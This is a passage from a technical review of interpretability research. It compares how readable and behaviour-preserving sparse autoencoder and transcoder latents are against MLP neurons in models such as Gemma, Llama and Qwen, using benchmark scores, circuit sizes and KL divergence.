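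The readability of an SAE's latents only weakly predicted how well they steered. Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between average detection score and average steering score was 0.298. If we ignore ties, this means that in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher detection score also had the higher steering score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

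Part of the relationship may come from sparsity, which can affect both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with similar numbers of active latents per token (L0), the average correlation fell to 0.165, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, and −0.22 among those with an L0 of about 520. Each of these groups has only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be due to chance.

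The researchers then selected latents by how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed when they strengthened each latent. This raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. The correlation between an SAE's readability and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers infer that readability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best.

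The comparison doesn't establish that readable latents steer better than unreadable ones. It uses the average readability of each SAE's latents, not the readability of the selected ones, and it reports percentage gains, which depend on the starting score. An SAE whose steering score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 100% but still steers better. Researchers would need to compare individual latents within the same dictionary to test this.

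## Do dictionary latents outscore neurons when both are measured alike?

The 2023 studies generally found latents easier to describe than neurons, but two later comparisons disagree about how much easier. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B and made its neurons sparser by keeping only the most active ones on each token. Latents outscored these neurons by up to 0.26 in one comparison and by 0.01 in the other. Much of the disagreement may come from how the tests treat neurons.

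### What has to be equal

Sparsity matters because it changes the score a judge can get without using the description. Ten of the 14 passages in SAEBench's readability test are random. As Wang and colleagues explain, each passage has 21 tokens and counts as activating if the unit exceeds 1% of its maximum on any of them. If a unit does so on one token in 1,000, independently of the other tokens, it will be active in only 2% of random passages, and a judge that always answers "none" will get about 70% right. If it does so on one token in ten, it will be active in 89% of random passages, so answering "none" will get 8% right and answering "all" will get 92%. A description as vague as "English text" could score very well for a unit that is almost always active, while a more precise one could score badly because it would lead the judge to mark too few passages as active. Karvonen and colleagues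 recommend comparing dictionaries at several levels of sparsity, with an L0 between 20 and 200, because many of the benchmark's measures depend strongly on sparsity.

Scores also depend on which part of the activation range a test samples, since strong activations are easier to recognise than weak ones. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people had to spot the one passage in a group that did not activate a latent. They were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the other passages came from the strongest activations. A test that uses only strong activations will therefore overstate how interpretable neurons are if they have a single meaning only when they fire strongly.

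Neurons in recent models can also take negative values. In Gemma and Llama, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers that the layer computes from its input, and either can be below zero. Suppose a neuron is at +3 on legal text and −3 on recipes. If a test counts only positive values as active, the description "legal text" can get a perfect score although it covers only half of the neuron's behavior. A dictionary would use two latents to represent the same behavior, and both would count towards its average score.

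Finally, a larger set of units can divide the same activity into narrower pieces, which are often easier to describe. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) separated this effect from that of sparsity. They trained small five-layer models on children's stories, some with ordinary MLPs and some in which only the eight most active neurons in each layer could fire on a token. The judge received ten activating and ten silent passages per neuron, so random guessing would score 0.5.

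| Neurons per layer | Active neurons per token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Having 32 times as many neurons raised the score by 0.10, and limiting how many could fire raised it by another 0.20. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text about as well as the ordinary model with 1,024 neurons. Each score comes from 100 neurons in a single small model. The sparse model was also trained with the limit in place, unlike a model whose neurons researchers switch off after training.

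Even when all of this is equal, the layout of the test can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored fuzzing tests (the kind with marked tokens) for 500 latents. Most activating passages had the strongest token in the centre. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (on marks that Chen reconstructed), compared with 0.838 for the language models used as judges. In the few cases where this rule was wrong, the judges rarely made the same mistake, so they may not have been relying on position. Detection tests and SAEBench don't have this problem because they don't mark tokens.

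### Latents against the most active neurons

Paulo and colleagues compared latents with neurons in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, keeping either the 32 or the 256 most active neurons on each token. These are the median scores:

| Units | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131,000 latents | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.57 | 0.59 |
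| Llama, 262,000 latents for the MLP | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Dictionary with random weights | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

This test meets several of the conditions. The sample is balanced, so always giving the same answer scores 50%, however often the unit fires. The activating passages come in equal numbers from each tenth of the unit's activation range. The dictionaries for Gemma mostly had between 30 and 70 latents active per token, which is close to 32 neurons.

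The number of units is less closely matched. Both models have about 14,000 neurons per layer, so the Llama dictionary has about 18 times as many latents as a layer has neurons. The Gemma dictionary with 16,000 latents is the closest match, and it scores 0.11 higher than the top 32 neurons on both tests. That lead is smaller than the 0.26 for Llama but still large, since the neurons score only 0.09 above guessing on detection. Llama's neurons scored no better than an untrained dictionary.

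Reducing the number of neurons from 256 to 32 raised the scores by at most 0.03, so this kind of sparsity explains little of the latents' lead in this test.

### Scores and variance explained side by side

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a different conclusion with SAEBench. The title refers to the view of an MLP as a memory in which each neuron has a key, the input pattern that activates it, and a value, the vector it adds to the output. The MLP's output is then a weighted sum of its neurons' values, just as a dictionary's output is a weighted sum of its latents' vectors, but the neurons need no extra training.

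The researchers tested the MLP layers of five models and compared the neurons with public SAEs trained on the MLPs' outputs. For Gemma 2 2B they also had transcoders. They scored the neurons twice, once with all of them active as usual and once with only the top ten on each token. GPT-4o wrote and judged the descriptions. For one middle layer of each model, the results were:

| Units | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13: score | Variance explained | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16: score | Variance explained |
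|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.782 | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.594 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.637 | – | – |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 1.000 | 0.751 | 1.000 |
| Top 10 neurons | 0.772 | 0.160 | 0.807 | 0.238 |
| All neurons, random model | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.656 | 1.000 |

Keeping only ten neurons reduces the SAE's lead from 0.072 to 0.010 in Gemma and from 0.066 to 0.010 in Llama. It also removes 84% of the variance in Gemma and 76% in Llama. The SAE explains 4.4 times as much variance as the ten neurons in Gemma and 2.5 times as much in Llama.

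The neurons' perfect coverage is in the other row, where all the neurons together explain 100% of the variance by definition, because their weighted sum is the layer's output. The random model gets 1.000 for the same reason, although it has learned nothing. Ye and colleagues are right that neurons avoid reconstruction error and that sparse neurons score nearly as well as latents, but no single set of neurons in the table does both.

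Sparsity also differs in this comparison. The Gemma dictionaries have about 100 latents active per token, whereas the researchers kept only ten neurons. When they kept more neurons in the same Gemma layer, the readability score fell. Keeping 100 would also explain more variance, so a comparison at equal L0 would probably show a smaller difference in coverage and a larger one in scores.

The selection of neurons also complicates the comparison, because it keeps the ten with the largest absolute values for each token, while the benchmark counts only positive values as active. If half of the kept values are negative, the descriptions cover only about five neurons per token, but the variance explained includes all ten. The dictionaries also have more units, which may favour the latents. In Gemma, there are 16,384 latents and 9,216 neurons.

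Sparsifying to ten neurons raised the score from 0.727 to 0.766 in the smallest of seven Pythia models, which has 2,048 neurons per layer. In the other six, the score changed by less than 0.01 in either direction. Larger MLPs didn't score better. The average for all neurons fell from 0.727 in the smallest model to 0.693 in the one with 20,480 neurons per layer. This doesn't contradict the results from *Sparse Transformer*, because the Pythia models differ in much more than the width of their MLPs.

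The random model is a useful baseline only for the row with all neurons, where trained neurons beat random ones by 0.031 in Gemma and 0.095 in Llama. Without a score for the top ten neurons of a random model, we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.710 to 0.772 reflects clearer meanings and how much would come from sparsity in any network. The same uncertainty applies to the SAE's score, since dictionaries trained on random transformers can score well too.

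### How two tests of the same model can disagree

Paulo and colleagues found a detection score of 0.53 for sparse neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, on a test where guessing gets 0.50. Ye and colleagues found 0.807. SAEBench's higher baseline of about 0.71 explains part of the difference, but not why latents lead neurons by so much less in one test than in the other.

The range of activations could explain that. SAEBench chooses two of the strongest passages and draws two more with probability proportional to activation, so weak activations seldom appear. Suppose a neuron's description fits only the strongest tenth of its activations. The judge recognises 90% of those but calls only 5% of the rest activating, the same rate as for random text. Suppose also that a latent's description works equally well at every strength, and the judge recognises 65% of the latent's activations, again with 5% false alarms.

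| Test | Neuron | Latent | Latent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passages from across the range, 100 inactive | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 2 strongest, 2 weaker, 10 inactive | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The same two units score far apart in one test and close together in the other. The neuron would score 0.94 and beat the latent if the two weaker passages also came from the neuron's strongest tenth. These numbers are invented, and the real tests also differed in the judge, the dictionary and the number of neurons kept. But the example shows that one unit can have only a small lead on SAEBench even when the two descriptions differ greatly in how much of their unit's activity they fit.

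The choice of passages used to write the description has a similar effect. For a latent in Gemma 2 9B that fires on "buffer" and related words, Paulo and colleagues got a detection score of 0.74 when the describer was given only the most strongly activating examples, and 0.93 when it was given examples from the whole activation range. For a food-related latent, the strongest examples led to the higher score, 0.89 against 0.54. SAEBench gives the describer 15 passages, ten of which are among the strongest.

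### Absorption and the other benchmark results

Neurons had less absorption than dictionaries. On a scale where 0 means no absorption, the SAE scored 0.087 in Gemma and 0.097 in Llama, and the transcoder scored 0.025. The neurons scored 0.000 in both models, with or without the limit of ten. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that neurons are less redundant.

That is an advantage if the neurons represent first letters well, but the test doesn't show that they do. The random models, which can't have learned anything about spelling, scored 0.007 and 0.002. If no neuron clearly represents "starts with S", there is no general neuron for a more specific one to take cases from. A neuron that is active on most tokens also rarely fails to fire.

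Another test in the benchmark measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept, such as sentiment, from a few units:

| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | – |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Top 10 neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| All neurons, random model | 0.798 | 0.837 |

All the neurons together do nearly as well as the SAE. Using only the top ten gives a better readability score, but accuracy falls slightly below that of a random model, so limiting the neurons seems to discard much of the information about these concepts.

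Tests that change a model's behaviour give little evidence about which units are better. In the city-editing test, edits with any kind of unit changed the intended fact in about 1% of cases or fewer. They left other facts unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases, but an edit that does nothing would score 100%. SAEs did clearly better at removing gender information from a profession classifier, scoring 0.170 against 0.041 for all neurons in Gemma and 0.219 against 0.048 in Llama. However, Ye and colleagues warn that this score can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units one removes, and Chanin's audit also found the test unreliable.

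### Reading 200 units by hand

To check the automated scores, a member of the research team judged 50 units of each kind from Gemma's layer 13 without knowing which kind each one was. The annotator read the ten passages that activated each unit most strongly, then labelled the unit superficial if it responded to a surface pattern, such as the word "now", or conceptual if it responded to a broader idea, such as recipes.

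| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The SAE and the neurons score similarly here, unlike in the 2023 study by Bricken's team. The transcoder does better, with 27 interpretable units out of 50 compared with 14 for all neurons, a larger difference than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Ye and colleagues put more weight on the nearly equal numbers of conceptual units and note that the transcoder's extra interpretable units are mostly superficial. But a unit for a single word can still be a correct account of something the MLP does.

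The check is too small to establish that SAEs and neurons are equally readable. With 15 interpretable latents out of 50, the true share could be from about 17% to 43%. The only annotator saw just the strongest activations, and we don't know how far a second annotator would have agreed. The annotator found 70% of the SAE's latents uninterpretable, although the SAE's automated score was 0.782. That score is an accuracy and doesn't mean that 78% of latents have a clear meaning.

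The annotator also guessed which kind of unit each set of passages came from, and was right for 86% of the ordinary neurons but only 28% of the top-10 neurons, 18% of the transcoder's latents and 13% of the SAE's. According to the annotator, the ordinary neurons stood out because their activations were small and varied a lot, not because of the concepts they represented. The low accuracy on the top-10 neurons and the latents suggests that they look similar, at least to this annotator and at their strongest activations.

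### Do transcoders find the same units as the MLP?

The two methods can score similarly while finding different things. Ye and colleagues matched every neuron in the layer to the transcoder latent with the most similar output direction, and every latent to its most similar neuron. Only 527 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which is 5.7% of the neurons and 3.2% of the latents. 41% of neurons and 66% of latents had no counterpart above 0.3.

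The researchers offer two explanations. The transcoder may have broken neurons down into simpler parts, or it may have created units that the MLP doesn't have. They say they can't tell which from their analysis. Low similarity would also be expected if the MLP uses neurons in combination. Suppose a latent's direction is the sum of the output directions of 16 neurons, all equal in length and at right angles to one another. Its similarity with each of them is 1/√16, or 0.25, so it would count as having no counterpart even though it is made entirely of neurons' output directions.

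Among the unmatched units, 28% of the sampled latents and 16% of the sampled neurons had conceptual meanings, so a dictionary and the neurons may each reveal something the other doesn't. Matched neurons were interpretable most often, at 23 out of 50, compared with 9 out of 50 unmatched neurons.

### How large is the remaining lead?

On a test of 14 passages, the SAE's lead of 0.010 over the top ten neurons means that the judge gets about one more answer right for every seven units. The SAE's lead over all the neurons is about one answer per unit.

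It's hard to say whether the smaller lead is more than chance. Ye and colleagues report margins of about ±0.27 on the scores and describe them as two standard errors. If that is right, the SAE's score can't be distinguished even from the random model's. But the margins look more like the spread between individual units. If they are, and if each average covers 1,000 units, as it usually does in this benchmark, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.006. A lead of 0.010 would still be less than two standard errors in either model. However, the researchers describe the SAEs' advantage as small but consistent, which favours a real difference.

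Changes to the test set-up can easily move scores by more than this. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same kind of SAE on four text collections, and its average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688. The text collection, the random draw of passages, the describing model and the wording of the descriptions together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. Some of this variation would cancel out when researchers test latents and neurons on the same text with the same judge. But a lead of 0.010 from a single set-up gives little reason to expect the same order in another.

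The SAE's lead of about 0.07 over all neurons is harder to dismiss, though the two differ greatly in sparsity. The lead of 0.11 in Gemma 2 9B is also harder to dismiss, since the total and active numbers of units were roughly matched and the passages came from the whole activation range. The evidence so far favours latents on readability, but the size of their lead depends heavily on how much weight a test gives to weak activations. Neurons come closest when only ten of them remain, but they then explain less than a quarter of the layer's variance.

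## Do neurons or dictionaries reproduce more of what the model does?

A set of neurons that explains little of a layer's variance may still preserve much of the model's behaviour, if the model makes little use of the remaining variance. To measure how much behaviour is preserved, researchers either run the whole model on a sparse set of units or look for the smallest set that can carry out one task. In 2025, dictionaries did much better than neurons. Two studies from 2026 found neurons as good or better on some measures, after selecting them differently or adding a small trained correction.

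### Neurons above a threshold

Ameisen and colleagues used neurons as a baseline for the transcoders in their 18-layer model. They set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero. A high threshold keeps only the strongest activations, which are easier to describe, but loses more of the MLP's output, so the researchers tried a range of thresholds.

Even at the best thresholds, neurons gave a substantially worse combination of reconstruction error, sparsity and readability than either cross-layer or per-layer transcoders. For attribution graphs, the researchers chose the threshold at which neurons were about as readable as the latents in their smallest dictionaries. This sensibly held readability roughly constant while they compared how much of each graph depended on errors.

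The baseline put neurons at a disadvantage in other ways. It apparently used one threshold for all layers, although typical activations can differ a lot between them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Qwen 3 models, the threshold needed to keep a fixed number of neurons rises about tenfold from early layers to late ones. A single threshold would then remove most neurons in early layers or keep too many in late ones. The transcoders had also learned to approximate the MLP's full output, while nothing compensated for the neurons that the threshold removed.

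Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an activation threshold doesn't test the tracing method itself on neurons. A more direct test would keep every neuron running and use the method to identify the important ones. Ameisen and colleagues themselves expected that graphs of raw neurons would "yield plenty of interesting insights".

### Small circuits of neurons

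Arora and colleagues tested how few neurons a model needs for subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They measured performance, m, as the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

A circuit is a set of units, and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. To test a circuit, the researchers left its units alone and fixed all other units of the same kind at their average activations. They also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit's units. This gives two measures:

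$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m(M) is the average performance of the full model, m(C) is its performance with only the circuit working, m(C̄) with everything except the circuit working, and m(∅) with all the units fixed. Suppose these are 4.0, 3.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Faithfulness is then 3.3/3.5, or 0.94, and completeness is 0.2/3.5, or 0.06. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, unlike in attribution graphs.

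The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and four sentence templates, with 300 sentence pairs per template for choosing the circuit and 40 for testing it. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as its neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. The difference makes sense because each neuron writes to all 4,096 output coordinates, so a behaviour that depends on one neuron can require thousands of them.

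Circuit size also depends on how researchers choose the units. They can't test every combination, so they estimate each unit's effect on m and take the units with the largest estimates. A common method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on a contrasting sentence (such as one with "manager" instead of "managers") to its value on the actual sentence. At each step it measures how steeply m changes with the activation. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

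The gap closed when the researchers switched to a method called RelP. It multiplies the difference between a neuron's activations on the two sentences by a single slope:

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial \tilde{m}}{\partial v}$$

where x is the actual sentence, x′ is the contrasting one, and m̃ is the performance of a simplified model. The simplified model holds the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of the MLP's nonlinearity at their values on x, which makes almost everything else linear. One multiplication remains, because a neuron in Llama is the product of two numbers computed from its input. If these are 3 and 2, the neuron's value is 6. Multiplying each number by its slope gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, a total of 12, so RelP halves the slopes to make the credit add up to 6.

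With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits were also far smaller for hidden activations than for MLP outputs, and neurons were competitive with SAE latents. Circuits from a wider SAE were about the same size.

The rules of the comparison favoured the SAEs in one respect. An SAE circuit could include the reconstruction error as a node if the error's estimated effect was large enough. This node counted as one unit, even though it is a whole vector that can carry anything the dictionary missed. Neuron circuits reached similar results without such a node, since they have no reconstruction error.

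But a circuit only has to reproduce the difference between two verb forms in this task, so it could change the model's other predictions without affecting its score. Attention also runs as usual when MLP neurons are tested. The fixed units are held at their average values over similar sentences, so they already supply much of what the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons may need to carry little more than whether a noun is singular or plural.

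Arora and colleagues also traced a task with more steps, using the chat version of the same model and 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for Dallas had 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. On most of the 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

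These interventions are good evidence that single neurons can carry recognisable steps. They don't explain what the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit do, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Circuits can be much smaller in a model designed for the purpose. Korznikov and colleagues traced 15 next-word predictions in a model they trained with only eight active neurons per layer. In 14 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep at least 95% of the original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Eleven neurons were enough to predict "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The model is also very small, so its circuits should be simpler anyway.

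### Why variance and predictions can disagree

To measure how well a set of units preserves behaviour on ordinary text, researchers use KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

P(t) is the original model's probability for token t, and Q(t) is the replacement model's. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and largest when the replacement model gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under the original.

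KL divergence and variance explained can rank two sets of units in opposite orders. Suppose a layer's output varies in two directions. Its variance along the first is 99, but this variation has no effect on later layers. Its value along the second is always +1 or −1, with a variance of 1, and determines which of two possible next tokens is more likely. When the value is +1, the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. When it is −1, the probabilities are swapped.

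| What the units reproduce | Variance explained | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| First direction only | 99% | 0.33 |
| Second direction only | 1% | 0 |

Without the second direction, the model gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, so the divergence is 0.88 ln(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.5), or 0.33. Real layers are less extreme, but Sun and colleagues found directions that make up much of an activation's size and have little direct effect on the next token.

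The two measures often agree, as they did when Gao and colleagues varied only the size of a dictionary. They can disagree when the units come from different sources or are trained to optimize one of the measures. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) tuned an SAE for Gemma 2 2B either on KL divergence alone or on KL divergence and squared error together. The language model's loss was virtually the same either way, but the SAE tuned on KL divergence alone reconstructed the activations much less accurately. Karvonen's explanation is that different activations can lead to the same prediction. The model can therefore predict the right tokens from reconstructed activations that it would never have produced on its own.

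### Pruned neurons with a linear correction

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders on both measures. They kept the k most active neurons in each layer on each token (k was usually 32, 64 or 128), which avoids the problem with a single threshold. They also treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

Splitting neurons by sign is reasonable because the two signs respond to different inputs. In these models a neuron's activation is

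$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ measure how well the input matches two weight vectors, and σ is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and nearly leaves large positive ones unchanged. Strong activations mostly occur when $g_i$ is positive, while $u_i$ can have either sign. Positive activations are therefore strongest for inputs that match the sum of the two weight vectors, and negative ones for inputs that match their difference. The sum and the difference are nearly at right angles, so a description of one sign need not say anything about the other.

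Pruned neurons did badly without further changes. In Gemma 3 4B, their KL divergence was high and their fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, so always outputting the average would have been more accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this happened because Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream.

They then trained a linear correction for each layer,

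$$\hat{y} = W y + b$$

where y is the output of the kept neurons. W starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and training adjusts W and b to reduce both the unexplained variance and the KL divergence. The correction is small compared with a transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B, each W has about 6.6 million entries, while a transcoder with 262,000 latents has about 1.3 billion weights.

With this correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, meaning that they better preserved the model's predictions. The same was true of the other models that the researchers tested. But the transcoders still explained more of the variance in each layer's output.

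The learned matrix W can't change which neurons are active, but it can do more than rescale their output. Suppose the pruning removes a neuron that is usually weakly active whenever a certain kept neuron is strongly active. W can then add the missing neuron's typical contribution to the kept neuron's output. The low divergence therefore depends on both the kept neurons and W, and a full explanation of the replacement model would need to cover both.

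Adding more trained terms, such as a direct linear connection from the layer's input to its output, improved the variance explained but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture isn't relevant to the model's behaviour. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because structure that matters only for rare tasks hardly affects average predictions on web text.

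It's also unclear how far transcoders still lead in variance explained after these additions. In the main results for Gemma 3 4B, the extra terms close only part of the gap. But in the same paper's comparison across models, transcoders fall between neurons with W alone and neurons with W and the direct connection, so neurons with the direct connection would lead on both measures. Even then, the variance explained by the direct connection shouldn't be credited to the neurons, because that connection is a function of the layer's whole input.

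### Would transcoders benefit from the same training?

The most serious objection to this comparison is that the neurons did better on KL divergence, which only their correction was trained to reduce. The transcoders were mostly trained to reconstruct the MLP's output.

Dictionaries can also be trained on KL divergence. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained only to minimise the divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE in place. Training this way from the start takes a lot of compute, but Karvonen found that a short period at the end is usually enough. After ordinary training, 25 million more tokens of training on KL divergence and squared error together cut the increase in the language model's loss caused by inserting the SAEs by 20% to 50%.

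Karvonen also tried leaving the SAE unchanged and adding a small linear transformation after it, which is close to what Shabalin and Piotrowski did for neurons. This gave about 60% of the improvement from tuning the whole SAE. Combining the two was hardly better than tuning the SAE alone, so ordinary training seems to leave an error that several methods can easily correct.

Adding a trained matrix after each transcoder would therefore probably lower the KL divergence too, but we don't know whether it would fall below that of the neurons. Karvonen's SAEs replaced a single activation, whereas the transcoders replace MLPs throughout the model, so their errors build up from layer to layer.

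The correction has an advantage over tuning a whole dictionary because it doesn't change when a neuron fires in the original model, so descriptions of the neurons' inputs stay as accurate as before. Tuning a dictionary can change its latents, and Karvonen found that it improved some SAEBench scores and lowered others. But a matrix added after a transcoder would also leave its latents unchanged, so the fairest comparison would give the same correction to the neurons and the transcoder.

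The untrained comparison was also unfair. A transcoder is trained to approximate an MLP's output with few active units, while the pruned neurons were trained to function together with thousands of others. Their poor results before the correction mainly show that removing most of a layer's neurons disrupts its output.

### Concepts that neurons miss

KL divergence measures what a set of units preserves as a whole, but researchers often want a unit for a particular concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well units identify such concepts using 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, programming language and toxicity. For each task, they chose the most relevant units and measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

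Neurons matched or beat the transcoders on every model. In Gemma 3 4B, a single neuron averaged an AUC of 0.877 and a single latent 0.849. The neuron was better on 70 tasks, the latent was better on 18, and there was little difference on 25. The paper calls these neurons sparsified in one place and dense in another. This matters because Ye and colleagues found that keeping only ten neurons per token made neurons clearly worse at similar tasks, so a result for all neurons may not hold for the pruned set with the low KL divergence.

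The transcoders did better on tasks involving particular pairs of words. To investigate, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common phrases such as "social security" and "public health". The negative examples contained only one of the two words in its usual place, so a unit for "security" alone wouldn't be enough to identify the phrase.

By AUC, neurons seemed to do almost as well. With eight units from the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the average was 0.991 for neurons and 0.996 for the transcoder. But a unit can distinguish the phrase from its near misses without being a unit for that phrase. A neuron might respond slightly more to "social security" than to "national security" and much more strongly to something unrelated. The researchers therefore checked whether the passage that activated the chosen unit most strongly contained the phrase:

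| Model | Units | Strongest passage contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Neurons | 20.1% |

This is the transcoders' clearest advantage, but it depends heavily on their design. The plain TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 had nearly the same AUC as the Matryoshka one but rarely had a latent for the phrase itself. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP into many smaller ones and uses only a few of them on each token. It has many more neurons per layer, which may allow some to specialise in phrases.

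Transcoder latents also remain readable over more of their activation range. In a test on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a judge saw ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit another passage came from. The judge did about equally well for neurons and latents when the passages came from the top of each unit's range, but noticeably worse for neurons when they came from the whole range. The trained correction doesn't help with this because it doesn't change the neurons' activations.

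An example from Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests that transcoder latents can be more specific than single neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons, and some of these respond specifically to red. The example covers a single prompt, and the researchers regard it as preliminary evidence.

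Korznikov and colleagues deliberately created such mixing by compressing a sparse layer of their model into an ordinary one, in which each neuron combined about 150 of the original neurons. If large models contain layers like this, a list of their neurons could preserve every prediction and still be nearly impossible to interpret.

### Attribution graphs give mixed results

Neither neurons nor dictionaries consistently get higher replacement scores, which measure how much of the influence on the answer in an attribution graph comes from the prompt rather than from errors. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared graphs for 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

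The result for Gemma Scope is the opposite of the one for KL divergence. The two can differ because replacement scores depend on how accurately the units reproduce each step. An error at one layer that changes many later units lowers the score, even if those changes hardly affect the final prediction. Someone who wants to trace a computation step by step might therefore prefer a transcoder whose predictions are worse overall.

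### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared graphs for the same prompts and noticed that many transcoder latents looked like individual neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if the direction that activates it and the direction it writes both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above a cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7.

These latents are a minority of each dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as the others. The following figures are for four Gemma 3 models at a layer two-thirds of the way through, with a cutoff of 0.6:

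| Model | Share of latents that match a neuron | Share of activity from those latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

At a cutoff of 0.7, latents that matched neurons supplied, on average, more than half of the activity in the second half of the model for 7 of the 13 transcoders examined. The lowest share was 14%, in Qwen 3 1.7B. The share was usually smaller in the first half of the models. So in many late layers, someone using a transcoder is, on average, mostly looking at neurons, while in early layers more of what the dictionary shows is new.

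A matching latent only approximates its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical matching latent fired only about a third as often as its neuron when the researchers kept the top 32 neurons. The transcoder may be dropping some of the weaker, less consistent activations that make neurons hard to describe.

A transcoder should rediscover a layer's neurons if they are the units the layer really uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in their sparse model, where each layer's output is the sum of eight known neurons' outputs. They trained a transcoder and an SAE, each with as many latents as the layer had neurons. For each neuron, they found the latent with the most similar output direction. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output almost perfectly, with a normalised error of 0.01, but did not fully recover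 its neurons.

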